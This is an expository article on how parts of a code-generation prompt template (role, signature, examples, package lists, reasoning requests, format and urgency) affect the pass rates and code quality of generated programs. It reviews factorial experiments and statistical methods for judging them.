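# Prompt templates for code generation: how task framing, interface constraints and strategic guidance affect model-written programs

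## The parts of a code-generation template and how their effects are measured

A prompt template for code generation is a reusable text that a person or a program sends to a large language model to get working code back. It combines fixed wording with slots for the details of each task, such as what the function should do, its name and the inputs it accepts. Coding tools have built-in templates, as do the benchmarks that researchers use to rank models. A typical template states the task and specifies how the new code must fit the code around it, and some add advice on how to approach the work. Testing whether each of these parts improves the resulting programs is difficult because the results from different templates often differ by only a few percentage points.

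### One prompt, line by line

Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation*, print a prompt that contains almost everything a template might hold. It asks for a Python function, hydrate_time, that turns a count of nanoseconds into a clock time. With every optional line switched on, the prompt runs in this order:

| Line | Content | Part of the template |
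|---|---|---|
| Output instruction | Reply with one Python function in one code block | Task framing |
| Role | A developer who follows good practice for maintainability and writes simple, clean code | Task framing |
| Reasoning request | Think carefully and explain the answer step by step | Strategic guidance |
| Task sentence | "Convert nanoseconds to a time in fixed format." | Task framing |
| Input-output examples | 4523 and 3600 give 01:15:23+01:00; 4523605 and None give 01:15:23 | Interface constraint |
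| Signature | `def hydrate_time(nanoseconds, tz=None)` | Interface constraint |
| Package list | time, pytz and datetime are available, though the function need not use them | Interface constraint |

Task framing covers the objective, the model's role, and the tone and layout of the request. An interface constraint specifies how the program connects to other code, including its name, parameters and their types, data formats, and the libraries it may use. The simplest example is a function signature, the line that gives the function's name and parameters. Strategic guidance is text about how to reach a solution.

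Two of these lines don't fit neatly into one category. The output instruction specifies the reply more than the program, so it belongs with framing, but the software that extracts the code from the reply depends on it. The examples show the format of the input and output, which is interface, but they also show behaviour. They can also mislead the model. The number 4523 gives 01:15:23 only if it is in seconds, and 4523605 gives that time only if it is in milliseconds, but the task sentence and the signature both specify nanoseconds. A model that follows the examples will write a different function from one that follows the parameter name.

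The same categories apply to templates from quite different sources. In *Holistic Evaluation of State-of-the-Art LLMs for Code Generation*, Zhang and Kothari (2025) put 944 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming puzzles, into a template with a role, a description, a worked example, limits on the input values, a code skeleton, sample tests and closing instructions on style. The skeleton, the tests and, formally, the limits are interface constraints. But the limits also affect strategy, because an input that may reach two billion rules out some slow algorithms even if the prompt doesn't mention efficiency.

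### Three ways a line could matter

A line might supply a fact that the model cannot infer. The hydrate_time task sentence does not mention a time zone, so a model that sees neither the signature nor the examples has no reason to add a second parameter, and any call that passes two values will crash. If a line helps in this way, its benefit should disappear when another line already supplies the same fact. The benefit should also persist as models improve, because a better model still cannot infer someone else's arbitrary choice.

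A line may also steer the model towards or away from a familiar solution. Public code contains many ways to format a time, and naming pytz or asking for simple code may change which one the model uses. Steering can cause errors. Khojah and colleagues first wrote in the package line that the function uses the listed packages, and traced errors with the wrong packages to that wording. The milder phrase in the table reduced the problem. Such effects should appear as changes in style, library or algorithm, with gains on some tasks and losses on others that may largely cancel in the average.

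Finally, a template line might change how much the model reasons before it writes code. A request to go step by step could lead the model to work out the unit conversion and the time-zone offset first. This should help most on problems with several dependent steps, and least with reasoning models, which have learned in training to reason at length without being asked.

These are hypotheses, and a single line can have more than one effect. A function signature supplies facts, but a descriptive parameter name in it also steers the model. Comparing two pass rates cannot separate the three effects. Separating them requires testing prompts that already contain the fact the line supplies, testing different kinds of models, and examining how the programs fail.

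### Counting passes and reading failures

Most studies measure functional correctness, meaning whether a program passes the tests for its task. The usual score is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes. Generating exactly k programs per task and looking for a success gives a noisy estimate. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper that introduced the HumanEval benchmark, therefore generates a larger number n, counts the c programs that pass, and calculates

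pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that all k programs, drawn at random from the n, come from the n−c failures. Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a task and 4 pass. For k = 1 the score is 1 − 6/10 = 0.40. For k = 2 there are 15 pairs made up of two failures among 45 possible pairs, so the score is 1 − 15/45 = 0.67. (The tempting shortcut, 1 − 0.6², gives 0.64; it is too low because it allows the same failed program to turn up twice.) The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

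Pass@1, the share of generated programs that pass, matters most for templates, since a user normally wants one program that works. Studies differ widely in how many programs they generate, from 200 per task in the 2021 paper to three in Khojah and colleagues. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) used one for each task and template, so every task scores either 0 or 1. Where the settings allowed, the model always chose its most probable next token.

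A pass rate does not show why the other programs failed, but Python stops at the first error and names its type, which helps identify the cause. If hydrate_time takes one parameter and the test passes two, the result is a TypeError. Importing a function that the package does not contain produces an ImportError. Both errors indicate poor compatibility with the surrounding code, though the program's logic may be sound. An AssertionError means that the function ran but returned something other than the expected value. In the Khojah experiment, about 29% of GPT-4o's programs crashed because of poor compatibility or another runtime error, while 18% ran and gave wrong answers.

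The error type is only a clue, because the first error can hide others and a failed assertion may come from a requirement that the prompt never stated, such as the exact text format of a time zone. Khojah and colleagues also replaced each generated function's name with the expected one before testing. This is sensible for judging logic, but it means that a wrong name never counted as a failure, although it would in a real project. Their pass rates therefore probably understate how useful a signature is to the code that calls the function.

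Other languages and settings need more categories. Zhang and Kothari separate programs that do not compile, crash, give wrong output or exceed the time limit. Advice about efficient algorithms should affect the last category. Jadhav and colleagues asked for code inside JSON or XML, so they had to separate mistakes in the code from mistakes in the wrapping. When line breaks arrived with doubled escape characters, pass rates fell close to zero until the extraction software corrected the escaping. Without that correction, an experimenter would have wrongly attributed the failures to the template.

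### What the benchmarks already contain

A template's effect depends on what the benchmark's prompt already includes. For example, adding a function signature provides no new information if the prompt already has one.

HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a signature and a docstring (the description directly under a function's first line), often including examples. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) describes HumanEval+, which keeps the same problems but has 80 times as many tests and corrects wrong reference solutions. The paper reports that the pass@1 scores of the models it examined dropped by up to 19.3% on HumanEval+.

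**MBPP** (Mostly Basic Python Problems) has 974 short tasks for beginners. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) prints a version of the prompt that describes the model as an expert Python programmer, states the task in one sentence and lists three tests, which show the function's name and argument order.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built *CoderEval* from 230 Python and 230 Java functions in real projects, sorted into six levels by how much outside code each one depends on. They gave the models each function's docstring, name and signature without the surrounding file. Khojah and colleagues kept the 221 Python tasks whose reference solutions passed their tests, and removed hints such as examples from the descriptions so that they could add each part back in a controlled way.

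**BigCodeBench** leaves models the most room to improve of the correctness benchmarks on this list. *Vibe Coding*, a review from August 2026, reports that models score far below the benchmark's human baseline of 97%. Like the others, BigCodeBench grades only whether programs work, so researchers studying code quality must score the programs separately.

**LiveCodeBench** collects new programming problems over time and records their release dates, so testers can pick ones newer than a model's training data. Its LeetCode problems include a written statement, input-output examples and limits on the input.

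Several of these benchmarks have become less useful with age. *Vibe Coding* reports that frontier models score 95% or more on HumanEval and MBPP, and that most of the remaining errors come from noise in the data. At 95% on HumanEval, a better template could improve results on only eight tasks. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review from October, treats HumanEval+, MBPP+ and the latest LiveCodeBench release, whose 1,055 problems end in April 2025, as little more than points of comparison with earlier work.

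Contamination, the presence of test problems in training data, is the more troublesome defect. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models (models without instruction training) by letting them keep generating text after they had answered a question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write out other HumanEval problems word for word, with their reference solutions and even a typo from the original. It reproduced 96% of the benchmark's problems, compared with 74% for MiMo-V2.5-Base, 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base and 7% for Hy3-preview-Base. Removing credit for every leaked problem lowered the ERNIE model's HumanEval score from 100 to 3.7, though this is a lower bound because the model might have solved some of those problems unaided. A model that recalls the answer doesn't need the signature or the examples, so in experiments on recalled tasks, changing the template will appear to have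 little effect.

### How large a difference has to be

On a benchmark of 164 tasks, each task accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the score, so a template that scores 86.6% solves two more tasks than one that scores 85.4%.

The tasks are also a sample of all the tasks someone might have written, and a different sample would give a different score. The standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is √(p(1−p)/N) for a pass rate p on N tasks. At 85% on 164 tasks it is about 2.8 points, so a 95% confidence interval extends roughly 5.5 points either way. Running each template several times does not reduce this error. Yu and colleagues repeated their experiments ten times and found that pass@k had a standard deviation of only about 1%, but all ten runs used the same tasks. Similarly, the 7,072 prompts that Khojah and colleagues sent to each model were 32 versions of 221 tasks, so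 they carry less information than 7,072 separate tasks would.

Comparing templates on identical tasks has one great advantage. Most tasks are easy or hard under any wording, and they can be set aside. McNemar's test does this by counting only the tasks on which two templates disagree. Let b be the number that pass under template A and fail under B, and c the number that fail under A and pass under B (a different c from the one in pass@k). The test statistic is

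χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5% level. Jadhav and colleagues use the test for this reason, and report the ratio b/c as a measure of the effect's size.

Suppose template A solves 139 of 164 tasks and template B solves 147, a gap of 4.9 percentage points. If the scores are treated as two unrelated samples, the difference is not statistically significant. Pairing the results by task can change that conclusion. If A alone solves 2 tasks and B alone solves 10, the test statistic is 64/12, or 5.3, and B's lead is significant. An exact version of the test, which is better suited to such small counts, agrees. If A alone solves 12 tasks and B alone solves 20, the gap is still eight tasks, but the statistic is 64/32, or 2.0, and the difference could plausibly be due to chance. The pass rates are the same in both cases, so readers cannot judge a gap of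 this size from a study that reports only pass rates.

Someone who tests 31 template variants against a plain prompt at the 5% significance level should expect one or two to look significantly different even if none has any effect. The best scorer of the 32 prompts will also usually owe part of its lead to luck.

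## Factorial experiments that switch template parts on and off

A factorial experiment tests every combination of the things it varies. With two template parts, that means four prompts for each task: one with neither part, two with a single part, and one with both. Comparing the four gives the effect of each part and the interaction effect, which is the difference between what the parts achieve together and the sum of what they achieve separately. An experimenter who tests each part only on its own cannot measure the interaction. But each extra part doubles the number of prompts.

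### Eight features of a description, tested on Copilot

Fagadau, Mariani and colleagues (2024) ran an early and very large experiment of this kind on GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that works inside a programmer's editor. In *Analyzing Prompt Influence on Automated Method Generation*, they took 200 Java methods, half from GitHub projects and half from LeetCode, and rewrote each method's description in every applicable combination of eight features, which produced 124,800 prompts. Three features concerned grammar, such as active or passive sentences. The other five concerned content: how the text refers to the parameters, a one-sentence summary of the method's purpose, input-output examples, limits on the input values, and boundary cases, such as what to return when an array is null.

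Copilot did poorly by later standards, with about 75% of its methods failing to compile and 12% passing all their tests. Examples made the clearest difference, raising the shares that compiled and passed. A summary also raised the share that passed, particularly when it came at the start of the prompt. Boundary cases and limits on the input had no significant effect on correctness, and grammar had almost no effect.

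The findings on examples and summaries come only from the LeetCode methods, because the GitHub comments contained neither and the researchers chose not to add them. Each of those 100 methods appears in 1,152 versions, and the significance test counts every version as a separate case. The p-value of 0.04 for summaries is therefore weak evidence that a summary would help on a new set of methods. The p-value for examples was about 0.0001, so that result is more likely to remain significant in a test that accounts for the repeated versions.

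On the GitHub methods, Copilot wrote longer programs with more branches when the prompt spelled out a boundary case. For one method, defineLigand, it checked for a null argument only if the prompt mentioned null. Pass rates barely changed because such checks were sometimes unnecessary, or the rest of the code already implied them. On LeetCode, where the prompt could also contain examples, boundary cases did not affect the length of the code. Fagadau and colleagues think this is because examples and boundary cases convey some of the same information.

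That explanation remained a conjecture, because they analysed each feature separately even though they had generated every combination. They also put the method's signature in every prompt, so the experiment could not measure the signature's effect.

### The design of CodePromptEval

Khojah and colleagues built their dataset, CodePromptEval, from the 221 Python tasks in CoderEval. Its templates include or omit each of five lines from the hydrate_time prompt: the role, the reasoning request, the input-output examples, the signature and the package list. Every template keeps the output instruction and the task sentence. The combinations give 32 templates and 7,072 prompts. The researchers sent every prompt three times to GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Small 22B, at a setting that keeps the output fairly stable from run to run.

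Three of the authors wrote the examples by hand, two for each task, one showing a typical input and the other an edge case. Researchers often call such examples "few-shot", although the term usually means other tasks shown with complete solutions. Khojah and colleagues considered complete solutions impractical because a user would first have to choose the other tasks. They made the package lists by copying the import statements from the file that originally contained the function, so a list may name packages the function doesn't need.

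Each part is present in 16 templates and absent from 16 others that are otherwise identical, so every prompt in the dataset helps to measure the effect of every part.

To separate the effects, the researchers fitted a linear regression to the pass@1 scores. The regression starts from a base score and adds a fixed amount, called a coefficient, for each part in the prompt. It also adds an amount for each combination of parts, such as a signature together with examples. This additional amount is close to zero if two parts work independently and negative if they do the same job. Each coefficient has a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a coefficient at least that large if the true effect were zero.

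### Which parts raised the pass rate

Over all 32 templates, GPT-4o passed 52.2% of the time, Llama 50.5% and Mistral 46.9%. The differences between templates were larger than those between models, with about 10 points between GPT-4o's best and worst scores. The table gives four of GPT-4o's scores. Khojah and colleagues report the highest and lowest of the 32, and Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig (2026), in *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions*, extracted the other two from the original data.

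| Parts switched on | GPT-4o pass@1 | Equivalent number of tasks, out of 221 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning request | 47.1% | 104 |
| None | 47.5% | 105 |
| Input-output examples | 51.7% | 114 |
| Signature and input-output examples | 57.5% | 127 |

The template with only the reasoning request has the lowest score of all 32, but it is just one task behind the prompt with no optional parts. The best template is 23 tasks ahead of the worst, though some of that lead is probably luck.

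The regression supports the same ranking. A signature raised the pass rate significantly for all three models. Examples did so for GPT-4o and Llama, but not for Mistral. Roles, package lists and reasoning requests had no significant effect on any model. The experiment could have missed an effect of a point or two, so these results rule out only large benefits. The older GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had lower pass rates but responded to the parts in broadly the same way.

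The differences between templates are more reliable here than the absolute scores. When Rudyk and colleagues repeated three of the templates with GPT-4o, the templates ranked in the same order, but pass rates on the same tasks were 6.5 points lower on average.

### Why the gains did not add up

The effects of the parts did not add up. Examples alone raised GPT-4o's score by 4.2 points over the prompt with no optional parts, and the reasoning request alone lowered it by 0.4. If these effects were independent, the two parts together would add about 3.8 points to a template that already has a signature. They added 0.1, about one program out of 663. Switching on all five parts gave a lower score than the signature and examples alone.

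The main reason is probably that signatures and examples supply the same facts. The hydrate_time signature has two parameters, and the second may be None. The examples, "4523 and 3600" and "4523605 and None", show the same. The examples also show the output format, and the signature adds the parameter names, but either line is enough to stop a model from writing a function with one parameter. Khojah and colleagues also argue that both lines describe the interface, so the second line adds little. Lines that work by supplying missing facts should produce this pattern.

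The tasks also limit how much any template can help. Of the 221 functions, 144 use code from elsewhere in the same class, file or project, and none of the five template parts includes that code. Pass rates were 31% to 41% on functions that depend on other code in their class, and close to 90% on the 25 functions that need only Python's standard library. A better template can help mostly on the tasks in between, where the model can work out the logic but lacks information about the interface. If two parts each fix the same tasks, using both brings no further gain on those tasks.

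The role line had little effect on correctness for a different reason. Khojah and colleagues measured how similar each generated function was to the human-written one using CrystalBLEU, a score that counts shared short sequences of code but ignores those common to most Python programs. Adding a role or a signature significantly raised the similarity, while asking for reasoning raised it for Llama and lowered it for GPT-4o and Mistral. These lines therefore changed the code the models wrote, but the new versions were about as likely to pass as the old ones.

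Some interactions went in the other direction. The package list and the reasoning request were each among the weakest templates on their own, but adding either one to the signature gave slightly better results than the signature alone. These gains are small enough that they may well be due to chance.

### How the failures changed

Templates with a signature produced the fewest errors, and the templates with the most errors all lacked examples. Without a signature, GPT-4o's programs often stopped with a TypeError, because the model had guessed the wrong number or order of arguments, or with an ImportError. In some tasks, only the parameter self in the signature showed that the function was a method of a class. With a signature, a larger share of the failures were AssertionErrors, which indicate wrong results. These made up 48.1% of GPT-4o's failures in the template with a signature, examples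 and a package list.

Signatures can raise the share of failures that are wrong results without making a model's logic worse. Suppose that 50 of 100 programs fail, 30 because they crash and 20 because they return a wrong result. If signatures fix eight of the crashing programs and change nothing else, wrong results rise from 40% to 48% of failures, although their number stays the same. A signature can also turn a crash into a wrong result, which still brings the program closer to working, because a function that accepts the right arguments can run far enough to reveal a mistake in its logic.

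Examples can also fix logic errors. Khojah and colleagues read 40 randomly chosen failures, each on a task that GPT-4o or another model had passed with at least one other prompt. They found that examples mostly prevented AssertionErrors where the task description left an edge case or a data format unclear. One of the two examples was always an edge case, so the examples served the same purpose as Fagadau and colleagues' sentence on boundary cases, but with concrete values.

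The package list was less reliable. Naming a package can prevent import errors, but some programs failed with an ImportError even though the prompt had listed the packages. The researchers inspected five such prompts and found that when a listed package was local to the project or otherwise unfamiliar, the model had tried to import functions that the package does not contain. This cause is plausible because the list gives only package names, but five cases are too few to show how often it happens. An obvious remedy to test would be adding the signatures of the available functions to the prompt.

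These patterns held for GPT-4o and Llama. Mistral's errors showed no clear pattern, except that it tended to make more AttributeErrors when the prompt included a signature. An AttributeError occurs when a program uses a method or property that an object does not have.

### What renaming the functions hides

In one passage, Khojah and colleagues describe the renaming of functions before each test as replacing the whole signature. But many tests failed with TypeErrors from wrong arguments, so the parameters must have stayed as the model wrote them. The measured effect of including a signature in the prompt therefore comes from the number, order and names of the parameters, since the function's name was corrected under every template.

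Without the renaming, the pass rates of the 16 templates that lack a signature would probably have been much lower, and the signature's measured benefit much larger. Nothing in the task sentence for hydrate_time suggests the word "hydrate", so a model without the signature might reasonably choose nanoseconds_to_time. If other files in the project already call hydrate_time, the program fails at the first call, however good its logic. The same would happen on most tasks whose function name is not obvious from the description.

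Khojah and colleagues conclude that writing functions with current models does not require a strong emphasis on prompt techniques. That is a fair reading of their results for roles, package lists and reasoning requests, but the importance of signatures depends on who receives the code. A developer who reads a function before pasting it into a project can correct its name or add an argument in seconds, and the researchers judged that many of the failures they read would take less effort to fix by hand than with a new prompt. When software inserts the function automatically, the program fails if the signature is wrong, so the benefit measured in the experiment is a lower limit.

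### The cost in code quality

Khojah and colleagues also ran Pylint on the programs that passed. This tool flags "code smells", which are signs that code may be hard to maintain. Functions from templates with a signature or examples had more smells than those from other templates. With examples, 71% of GPT-4o's functions had no docstring, compared with 22% when the template combined a role, a reasoning request and a package list. Adding examples to a template with a role and a reasoning request increased the smells by more than a third.

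A missing docstring is minor, and a second request could add one, but more serious smells also became more common, including those in Pylint's warning and error categories, such as unused imports, unused arguments and undefined variables. Some unused arguments may be a direct result of compatibility, because a function must accept any value the rest of the project passes to it, even if its code ignores that value.

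Part of the difference could come from which programs were compared. Only passing programs counted, and a signature or examples let the models pass some harder tasks, where even a good solution may be messier. Khojah and colleagues judged the differences too large for this to be the whole explanation.

The results for complexity are weaker than the paper's summary implies. The researchers measured cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through a function, and compared each program with the human-written one. No template made the programs significantly more complex than the human versions. Templates without a signature or examples tended to make them slightly simpler, but for GPT-4o a signature mostly removed that difference. The probability that a GPT-4o function was more complex than the human one was 0.40 with only a package list, 0.45 with no optional parts and 0.46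 with only a signature, where 0.5 would mean no difference. Simpler code is not always better, because the generated programs may, as Khojah and colleagues point out, leave out corner cases that the human authors handled and the tests do not check.

The role line had a small opposite effect, with fewer smells and slightly fewer passes. The line also asks the model to avoid code smells and write simple and clean code, and the model may have responded to that request rather than to the role. Khojah and colleagues doubt that a plain "software developer" role would have the same effect.

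### Newer models

The strongest evidence on signatures comes from models released in 2024. If a signature works mainly by supplying facts, it should still help current models. A factorial experiment that switches the signature on and off for a current model would test this directly, but the closest later experiments either leave the signature out or include it in every prompt. Rudyk and colleagues replaced the signature and the role with other techniques. Jadhav and colleagues varied format, role and urgency on HumanEval+, where every prompt already contains a signature. *More Than a Score* (2025) varies the level of detail in the task description and keeps the signature fixed.

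*The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models covered here, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, but varied only the role. Neither of its two engineer roles made Claude Opus's programs more correct, which agrees with the CodePromptEval result for roles.

A small experiment with GPT-4.1 does vary interface information. *NPUEval* (2025), a benchmark of short programs for neural processing units (chips that speed up AI calculations), tests five versions of the prompt. Four of them form a complete two-by-two design, adding examples, the input and output sizes, both or neither to the description. When the prompt stated the sizes, adding examples helped GPT-4.1 pass more tests. When it didn't, adding examples made the results worse, because the model took the sizes from the examples, whose arrays were much smaller than those in the tests.

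The interaction here is more serious than in CodePromptEval, where examples lost most of their value when the prompt also included a signature. In NPUEval, examples became harmful because the prompt lacked a fact about the interface, and the model filled the gap with a detail meant only as an illustration.

A signature fixes how other code calls a function but does not describe the code that the function has to call. Rahman, Khatoonabadi and Shihab (2025), in *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks*, gave seven models the skeletons of 400 classes from open-source Python projects, with the signature of every method. The models completed 25% to 34% of these classes correctly, compared with 84% to 89% on an artificial benchmark of self-contained classes. Most failures on the artificial classes were AssertionErrors. On the real classes, AttributeErrors and TypeErrors were the most common, because the programs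 used attributes and types that did not match the surrounding code.

Rahman and colleagues also added code from similar classes to the prompt. This improved correctness by 4% to 7% when the documentation was incomplete, and it reduced logic errors. But like the package list in CodePromptEval, the added code occasionally caused new errors when a program relied on an unavailable dependency.

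## Experiments on roles, rules, tone and layout

Signatures and examples raised pass rates in the factorial experiments because they gave the model information about the function it had to write. A role, a standing rule, a request to be careful or a JSON layout is usually the same for every task. Such text can steer the model or change the form of its reply, but it doesn't supply missing facts about the task. Several experiments from 2026 measured how much it affects generated code.

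### Rules added one at a time

Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026), in *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, wrote five versions of a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. The shortest describes the model as a highly skilled code generator and states the task. The second adds a rule to follow the signature, parameters and output type strictly. The third adds an instruction to handle invalid input, the fourth to reason privately step by step, and the fifth to cover enough edge cases to "pass all potential unit tests". The prompts grow from 21 tokens (word fragments) to 117.

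The researchers ran the prompts on CoderEval's 230 Java and 230 Python functions with four open models: three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, which is trained for code, and the general-purpose GPT-OSS-20B. They tested each prompt with no demonstrations, with three fixed demonstrations (other tasks shown with complete solutions), and with three that software retrieved for their similarity to the task. They scored each setup separately on the most probable program, on one randomly sampled program, and on whether any of five sampled programs passed. These choices combine to make 360 configurations.

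The table shows pass@1 (%) for the most probable program, without demonstrations. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the shortest prompt.

| Language and model | Shortest prompt | + signature | + invalid input | + reasoning | + edge cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, Qwen 1.5B | 32.6 | 35.7 | 27.4* | 27.0* | 26.5* |
| Java, Qwen 7B | 32.6 | 36.5 | 35.7 | 36.1 | 35.2 |
| Java, Qwen 32B | 37.4 | 37.4 | 41.7 | 42.6* | 39.6 |
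| Java, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.6 | 42.2 | 37.8 | 40.4 | 40.0 |
| Python, Qwen 1.5B | 18.7 | 19.1 | 15.2 | 15.7 | 14.8 |
| Python, Qwen 7B | 19.6 | 20.9 | 20.0 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| Python, Qwen 32B | 23.9 | 26.5 | 24.3 | 23.9 | 24.3 |
| Python, GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9 | 24.3 | 20.4 | 22.6 | 17.0 |

The signature rule gave the best score in six of the eight rows, though none of those gains was significant. Later rules hurt the smallest model in Java and helped the largest Qwen model slightly. Python scores hardly changed, and across all settings only two of 144 comparisons with the shortest prompt were significant. Both involved the smallest model, and one was a gain while the other was a loss.

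The rules mattered much more when the prompt also contained demonstrations. With the shortest prompt, three fixed demonstrations cut the 32B model's Java passes from 86 methods to 16. Adding the signature rule raised the count to 39, and the rule on invalid input raised it to 68, but the reasoning rule then lowered it to 52. In Java, 59 of the 96 comparisons with demonstrations were significant, all in favour of the longer prompts. But no combination of rules and demonstrations beat any Qwen model's best Java score without demonstrations, so the rules mostly recovered passes that the demonstrations had lost.

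Cheng and Mastropaolo suggest that small models handle dense instructions poorly, and that Python's compact syntax gives rules less to act on than Java's declared types. The language explanation is hard to judge because the Java and Python tasks are different functions. The wording of the rules may explain the uneven results more simply. A rule to handle invalid input does not specify whether a null argument should raise an exception or return null, and a model that chooses differently from the tests will fail them, so the same rule can fix one program and break another. Each prompt also keeps all the earlier rules, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the reasoning or edge-case rule.

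The Java method readFrom shows how passing the tests can depend on facts that no rule in the prompt supplies. It copies an input stream into a buffer belonging to the surrounding class. In the original project the buffer is an array of bytes, and fields named pointer and size track its contents. Under the first two prompts, the 32B model wrote identical code that treats the buffer as a different type. Under the third it used an array but reset a field called position, and under the fifth it reset one called readPointer. Neither field appears in the original solution. Only the code from the fourth prompt passed. It is the same as the third except that it leaves out the line that resets position, so a guess about a field name probably decided the result, whatever the reasoning rule contributed. The passing code also assumes that the stream reports its full length in advance, so Cheng and Mastropaolo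 expect it to be brittle outside the tests.

### Format, role and urgency together

Jadhav and colleagues combined three output formats (free-form, JSON and XML), three roles (none, a developer, and a senior Python developer with 15 years' experience) and three levels of urgency (none, a request for thoroughness, and a production outage that puts a job at risk) into 27 prompts. They ran each prompt on 164 tasks with five OpenAI models, collecting 22,140 programs.

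They measured the interaction effect by comparing the score of a combined prompt with a prediction:

I = Y_actual − (Y_base + Δ_format + Δ_role + Δ_urgency)

Y_base is the pass rate of the plain prompt, and each Δ is the change in that rate when one part alone is added. A negative I means the combination did worse than its parts would predict. The largest value of I came from GPT-4o-mini with JSON, the senior role and moderate urgency. The table's scores for the role alone and the urgency text alone are calculated by subtraction from the predictions that Jadhav and colleagues report.

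| GPT-4o-mini prompt | Tasks solved, out of 164 | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 121 | 73.8% |
| JSON only | 130 | 79.3% |
| Senior role only | 117 | 71.3% |
| Moderate urgency only | 135 | 82.3% |
| All three, predicted | 140 | 85.4% |
| All three, measured | 120 | 73.2% |

The combined prompt scored 73.2 against a predicted 85.4, an interaction of −12.2 points, or 20 tasks. It solved one task fewer than the plain prompt. Six of the eight three-part combinations beat the plain prompt on GPT-4o-mini, and none scored below it on GPT-4o. Jadhav and colleagues call this pattern degradation, but mostly the combined gains were smaller than the sum of the separate gains, as with signatures and examples in CodePromptEval.

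The plain prompt also has an outsized influence on the formula. Replacing each Δ with the difference it stands for gives

I = Y_actual − (Y_format + Y_role + Y_urgency − 2 × Y_base)

If the plain prompt's measured score is too low, the prediction is too high by twice the error. On GPT-4o-mini, 43 tasks failed under the plain prompt. If ten of those failures were correct programs that the extraction software had damaged, and the other prompts were unaffected, the entire −12.2 interaction would disappear. The same error would push the interactions for all eight combinations in the same direction, so the eight negative results are not independent evidence.

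Such an error is possible because replies from these models could not exceed 512 tokens, and a free-form reply that begins with a long explanation may lose the end of its code. The significance tests don't resolve the question. Jadhav and colleagues found a significant gap (p = 0.004) between the best single-part prompt and the worst three-part prompt, but that pair can be identified only after seeing the scores. The difference between JSON alone and the full combination was not significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.076).

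GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini showed no such pattern. Their scores varied by only six or seven points across the 27 prompts, and their average interactions were slightly positive, at +1.3 and +1.7. Jadhav and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's work on instruction following in that model family. Another possible reason is that both models scored within three points of their best on the plain prompt, so no low baseline inflated the formula's predictions.

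Roles made little difference to any of these four models. Averaged over the other parts of the prompt, the three role settings were never more than 1.7 points apart. The wrapper mattered more for the older family, where XML beat JSON by 6.6 points on GPT-4o-mini and 5.0 on GPT-4o. On the GPT-4.1 models, the gap was under one point. Code inside a JSON string needs escape characters for every quotation mark and line break, while XML tags can enclose it almost unchanged.

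### Why o3-mini failed on the plain prompt

The fifth model, the reasoning model o3-mini, solved 98 tasks (59.8%) with the plain prompt and 150 (91.5%) with its best prompt. Across all roles and levels of urgency, it averaged 88.6% with JSON and 88.1% with XML, about 11 points more than with free-form replies. Jadhav and colleagues propose that the model's hidden reasoning separates problem-solving from formatting, so that a required format serves as a helpful template. But the best result shows that o3-mini can solve far more than 98 of the tasks, so its low score with the plain prompt may partly reflect how it delivered its answers.

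For free-form replies, the extraction software looked for Markdown code fences and, if it found none, tried to find a function by its indentation. OpenAI's reasoning models avoid Markdown in the API by default, according to documentation quoted in *O3-mini API*, a thread on the company's developer forum. The documentation advises developers who want Markdown to include the words "Formatting re-enabled" in their instructions. In another thread, *O3-mini does not format text in API*, a user who did this got fenced Python code. Many of o3-mini's plain replies therefore probably reached the fallback method, which could easily drop an import or a helper function. In JSON or XML replies, a field or tag marks where the code begins and ends.

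Missing fences cannot be the whole explanation, because every prompt with at least one added part scored between 77% and 92%, including those that added only a role or an urgent sentence and still left the reply free-form. The plain prompt may have stood apart because it contained no request. Jadhav and colleagues built each user message from the urgency text, the format instructions and the function signature, so without the first two, the message may not have included an instruction to complete the function. A model could reasonably reply to such a message with only the function's body or a discussion of the function, and either reply would fail the tests.

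Their software recorded how it extracted each program, so counting those records for o3-mini would show how much of the gap came from packaging. Without that count, the 59.8% is weak evidence about reasoning. For o3-mini, unlike the other models, Jadhav and colleagues moved the roles into the user message, saying that the model does not support system messages. According to Microsoft's documentation, however, o3-mini accepts system messages and treats them as developer messages.

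A required format can reduce accuracy for reasons other than extraction. *The Format Tax (2026)* counted correct answers to reasoning problems whether or not the reply had a valid format. Software that blocked format errors raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% in free text.

The effect of asking for a structured format varies greatly. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), requesting JSON or XML lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on hard mathematics by 28 points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested three small open models on easier school problems and found that requesting JSON barely lowered scores, while forcing the format during generation lowered them by 1.2 to 25.3 points. One likely reason for the difference between the papers is that hard problems need more written working, and a strict format leaves less room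 for it. It is uncertain whether this carries over to code.

### The same task in five layouts

Thureck, Kühnen and Jacobowitz (2026), in *PromptResponse*, changed the layout of the task instead of the answer. They tested HumanEval's original prompts and versions converted to JSON, Markdown and YAML (a plain-text format for structured data), which kept the original wording, including spelling mistakes. A fifth version, called "tuned", had rewritten docstrings. GPT-4o attempted each task ten times in each version, for a total of 8,200 attempts. Every request opened with the same role and the same instruction to solve the problem and return only the function.

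| Version of the prompt | Average pass rate | Tasks passed in all ten attempts | Tasks failed in all ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | 0.901 | 131 | 8 |
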